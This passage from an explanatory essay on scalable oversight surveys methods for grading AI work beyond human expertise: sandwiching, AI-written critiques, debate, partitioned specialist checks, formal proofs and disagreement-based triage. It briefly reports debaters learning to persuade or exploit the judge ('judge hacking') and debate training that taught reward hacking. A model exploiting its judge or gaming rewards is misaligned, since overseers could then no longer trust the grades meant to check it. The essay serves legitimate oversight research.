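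Those specialists could at least solve the problems. When nobody can, grading methods are also hard to test, because nobody knows which grades are right. Researchers therefore study a smaller version of the problem, in which somebody knows the right grades.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra called this "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), because the model's ability lies between that of a less able group of people and that of experts. The less able group tries to get good work out of the model, using any AI help it likes but no help from the experts. At the end, the experts check whether the group reached the same judgements they would have.

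Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, which had absorbed far more medical knowledge than the average Reddit user but was as likely to imitate that user as to give its best advice. If people without medical training could reliably get good advice from it, the same method might work on a model that knows more than any doctor. Cotra sees no particular reason why a method that works across several subjects and levels of ability should fail once the model passes the best humans. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites some evidence against this from Engels and colleagues, who experimented with four oversight games and found that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

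*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial that used answer keys in place of the experts. Participants got 57 percent of difficult exam questions right on their own and 75 percent after chatting with a model. The model alone got 66 percent at best, and experts would get an estimated 90 percent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and found that participants were right less often when they asked the model more than one thing, though the longer conversations may have been about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People who do this can get more answers right than either they or the model would alone, without evaluating the model's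 work, but the advantage disappears once the model can answer everything the person can.

### When the experts in the sandwich disagree

HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases, which suggests that people disagree more about the standards for judging medical advice than a commenter on Cotra's post thought. This is a problem for sandwiching because it uses experts' verdicts to judge its results.

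Suppose that the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts are wrong on a share *r* of answers. A method's true accuracy can then differ from its measured agreement with the experts by up to *r*:

$$|A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{measured}}| \le r$$

If *r* is 10 percent, a method that agrees with the experts on 86 percent of answers could be right on anywhere from 76 to 96 percent of them. We can be sure which of two methods is more accurate only if their scores differ by more than 2*r*, which here is 20 points. Grading more answers does not narrow the range of possible accuracy.

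A group can therefore score well by imitating the expert, mistakes included. Suppose one group's AI assistant has learned an expert's habits so well that the group reproduces all the expert's verdicts, including the 10 percent that are wrong. The group scores 100 percent but is right 90 percent of the time. A second group misjudges only 4 percent of answers, all of which the expert judged correctly. It scores 86 percent but is right 96 percent of the time, so the worse method scores 14 points higher in the experiment.

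Disagreement between experts sets a minimum for *r*. When two experts give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, provided a right verdict exists. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement, which for HealthBench's physicians is about 11 percent. Scoring each method against an expert whose grades and writings were not used to build the assistant would reveal some of the imitation, but not mistakes that the whole field shares.

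### Critiques written by a model

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible faults in the answer. A model writes the list, ideally quoting the passage each objection refers to, and a person checks each objection before giving a grade. This works if checking an objection is easier than finding it.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested the quality of such objections on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from AI agents that could also read the papers' code and supplementary files:

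| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82 percent of those were correct, so a model can show a specialist something new. The second column may overstate the models' performance, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, which encouraged them to leave out trivial ones, while the human reviewers had no limit. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14 percent of the time, so the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewers is imprecise.

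A critic that is usually right can still mislead someone who can't tell when it is wrong. If each of five criticisms has an 86 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, all five are correct with probability

$$0.86^5 \approx 0.47$$

so more than half of such lists contain a false objection. Kim and colleagues trace most of the incorrect criticisms to three habits. The models lost track of material in long papers and supplements, exaggerated minor issues, and misunderstood the conventions of a subfield. A patient layperson could catch the first by searching the files, but only a specialist is likely to catch the last.

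Critiques can also make graders agree without making them better informed. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only one example, but anyone who saw only the scores from the four people who read the critique would think the conference paper was uncontroversial.

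How much an AI assistant shows raters affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters without special training checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time. Raters averaged about 69 percent working alone and 73 percent when they could see the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected.

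Showing raters quotations helped at first, but adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. Raters who saw the verdict did very well when it was right (84 to 86 percent) but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters as a group had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence made ratings significantly worse. A developer who chose the best display once and kept it could therefore harm the grades.

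In law and surgery, even long research didn't help people find the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Domain experts had verified the correct answers. Everyone saw answers from GPT-4, now outdated, and 75 percent of them were right. Half the participants also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it, so both groups would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

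Experts seem to notice bad advice, but noticing it may not affect what they do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose outputs included planted errors. The experts' average agreement was 2.73 with the planted errors and 3.85 with the correct outputs. Yet they revised 21 percent of their ratings after a planted error and 17 percent after correct advice. Correct advice should change more ratings than incorrect advice, unless the experts' first ratings were already sound.

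### Debate before a judge

A single critic may make mistakes that nobody contradicts. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Each debater can win by exposing the other's errors. The method rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debates help people judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The study included 507 people, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of up to 100 words. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison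 group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

Debate clearly moved some judges toward the correct answer, but random guessing would have scored 50 percent. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 judges and the other group about 80, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

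Other experiments with people also found modest gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, surgery and Lojban, and some first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did significantly better on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-round debate, perhaps because their raters ignored the debate.

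Models are less dependable judges of a debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer adopted the right one only 18 percent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The tendency among copies may be weaker in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed some of the judges to believe something false, but it is a reason not to build a jury from copies of one model.

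Debaters can learn what persuades the judge instead of what is true, a known danger that Carro and colleagues call judge hacking. They cite one recent study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking and another in which it taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a way to make persuasion irrelevant. A person accepts a model's claim only after it passes a series of checks, such as recomputing one entry in a table. Each check has a known limit *p* on how often it passes a false claim, and the person carries it out wrongly with probability at most *h*. If the checks are independent, a false claim survives *k* of them with probability at most

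$$(p + h)^k$$

With *p* at 0.20 and *h* at 0.05, five checks leave a chance of about one in 1,000. But someone has to establish *p*, which is fairly easy for arithmetic and very hard for a claim that a treatment suits a patient. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, which is false if the same misunderstanding affects all of them.

### Dividing an answer among specialists

Some answers are too broad for any one expert, but several experts together may cover them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a model's accuracy when each specialist can judge only one option in a multiple-choice question. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be certain that it isn't the heart.

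For each question, the organiser picks one of the *K* options at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary answer key. If the specialist says no, the organiser knows one wrong option and checks whether the model chose it. A model that chose the right answer never matches a correctly rejected option, while a model that chose a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy, the share of rejected options it avoids is therefore

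$$q = A + (1 - A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

and solving for *A* gives

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Graders can estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the right answers by measuring how often it avoids an option they have rejected as wrong. If each question has four options and the model avoids the rejected one 90 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent.

The method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* rejections to match the precision of one full answer key. That is about four with four options and 70 percent accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20 percent accuracy. The method also magnifies errors in *q*. With four options, an error of two points in *q* becomes an error of six points in *A*.

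On medical abstracts sorted by disease, Yin and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8 percent from rejections alone and 70.4 percent from ordinary labels. But they generated the rejections from the answer key, so the test shows that the formula works, but not that specialists would reject options correctly. Real cardiologists might disagree about whether a case falls within their specialty.

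The method also depends on the options being separate. In a written treatment plan, a cardiologist could approve the blood-pressure drug and a rheumatologist could approve the painkiller, without either noticing that the two drugs together may damage the kidneys. Someone with some knowledge of each field has to be responsible for how the parts fit together.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can divide an argument into steps so small that a program can check every one. If a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof, no referee needs to go through it line by line.

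People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. One First Proof problem involved coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights adding up to 1. It asked for which *p* the heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. If the formal version said "for some weights" instead, a single coin carrying all the weight would be enough, because it lands heads with probability *p* and has a weight of 1. Lean would accept that short argument for every *p*, and a press release could describe it in the same words as a real solution. An expert has to check for this kind of mistake, but only needs to read a page of definitions, not the whole proof.

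A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result matters. Lean would accept both a proof of the coin statement for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, which the problem's authors already had, and one for *p* up to 1/3, which would be a breakthrough. Only someone who knows the field can see the difference in importance. Lean can't help with the bariatric question either, because no one can formally state what makes a yearly blood panel appropriate.

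### Disagreement as a guide to expert time

Outside mathematics, experts have to choose which answers to check, and they may not choose well by default. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), computer scientists and psychologists had to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests, and most started regrading every test by hand. After discussion, they proposed focusing on borderline passes, unusual answers, and tests with zero or full marks.

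Disagreement may show where human attention is most useful. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often the runs agreed. When no more than 62 percent supported the same verdict, they used human ratings instead. Only 280 of 1,918 sentences went to people, but overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, or to 91.3 percent when the raters could see the quotations. Using the human majority verdict on every sentence would have given 80.6 percent.

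Disagreement between models can also flag likely errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice exam questions, a second model of the same size but from a different family flagged errors as well as a much stronger one did. On open-ended trivia, stronger models flagged errors better, presumably because they had learned facts that the first model had not.

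But this kind of triage misses confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker made about 236 errors, roughly 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences that no person would have checked. A panel of models might miss such errors too, since two AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did.

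It therefore makes sense to reserve some expert time for answers chosen at random. A perfect checker would find about 40 errors in 100 of the doubtful sentences and about eight in 100 of the confident ones. Random checks find far fewer errors for the same effort, but without them nobody would know that 8 percent of the confident verdicts were wrong.

### Disagreement that no protocol removes

The other view is that some disagreement limits what grading can achieve. If the evidence is unsettled, a critique can list the gaps but can't fill them. Two debaters can make the best case for each treatment, but the judge must then choose between arguments of similar merit and may well choose the better speaker. Adding more specialists would give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides, but it wouldn't show which side is right.

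HealthBench gives each view some support, since missing information roughly doubled the rate of splits but explained little of the disagreement overall. One can often tell which kind of disagreement it is by giving the experts the same facts and each other's reasons, then asking again. This is time well spent if they then agree. If they still disagree, it is better to record the split and the reasons than to add graders until one side has a majority.

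Disagreements about values may remain after the evidence has been collected. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, but that doesn't settle which people to rely on. In the bariatric question, a large trial could show how many deficiencies yearly thiamine testing would catch. Physicians and patients could accept the result and still disagree about how many unnecessary blood tests are worth doing to catch one deficiency early.
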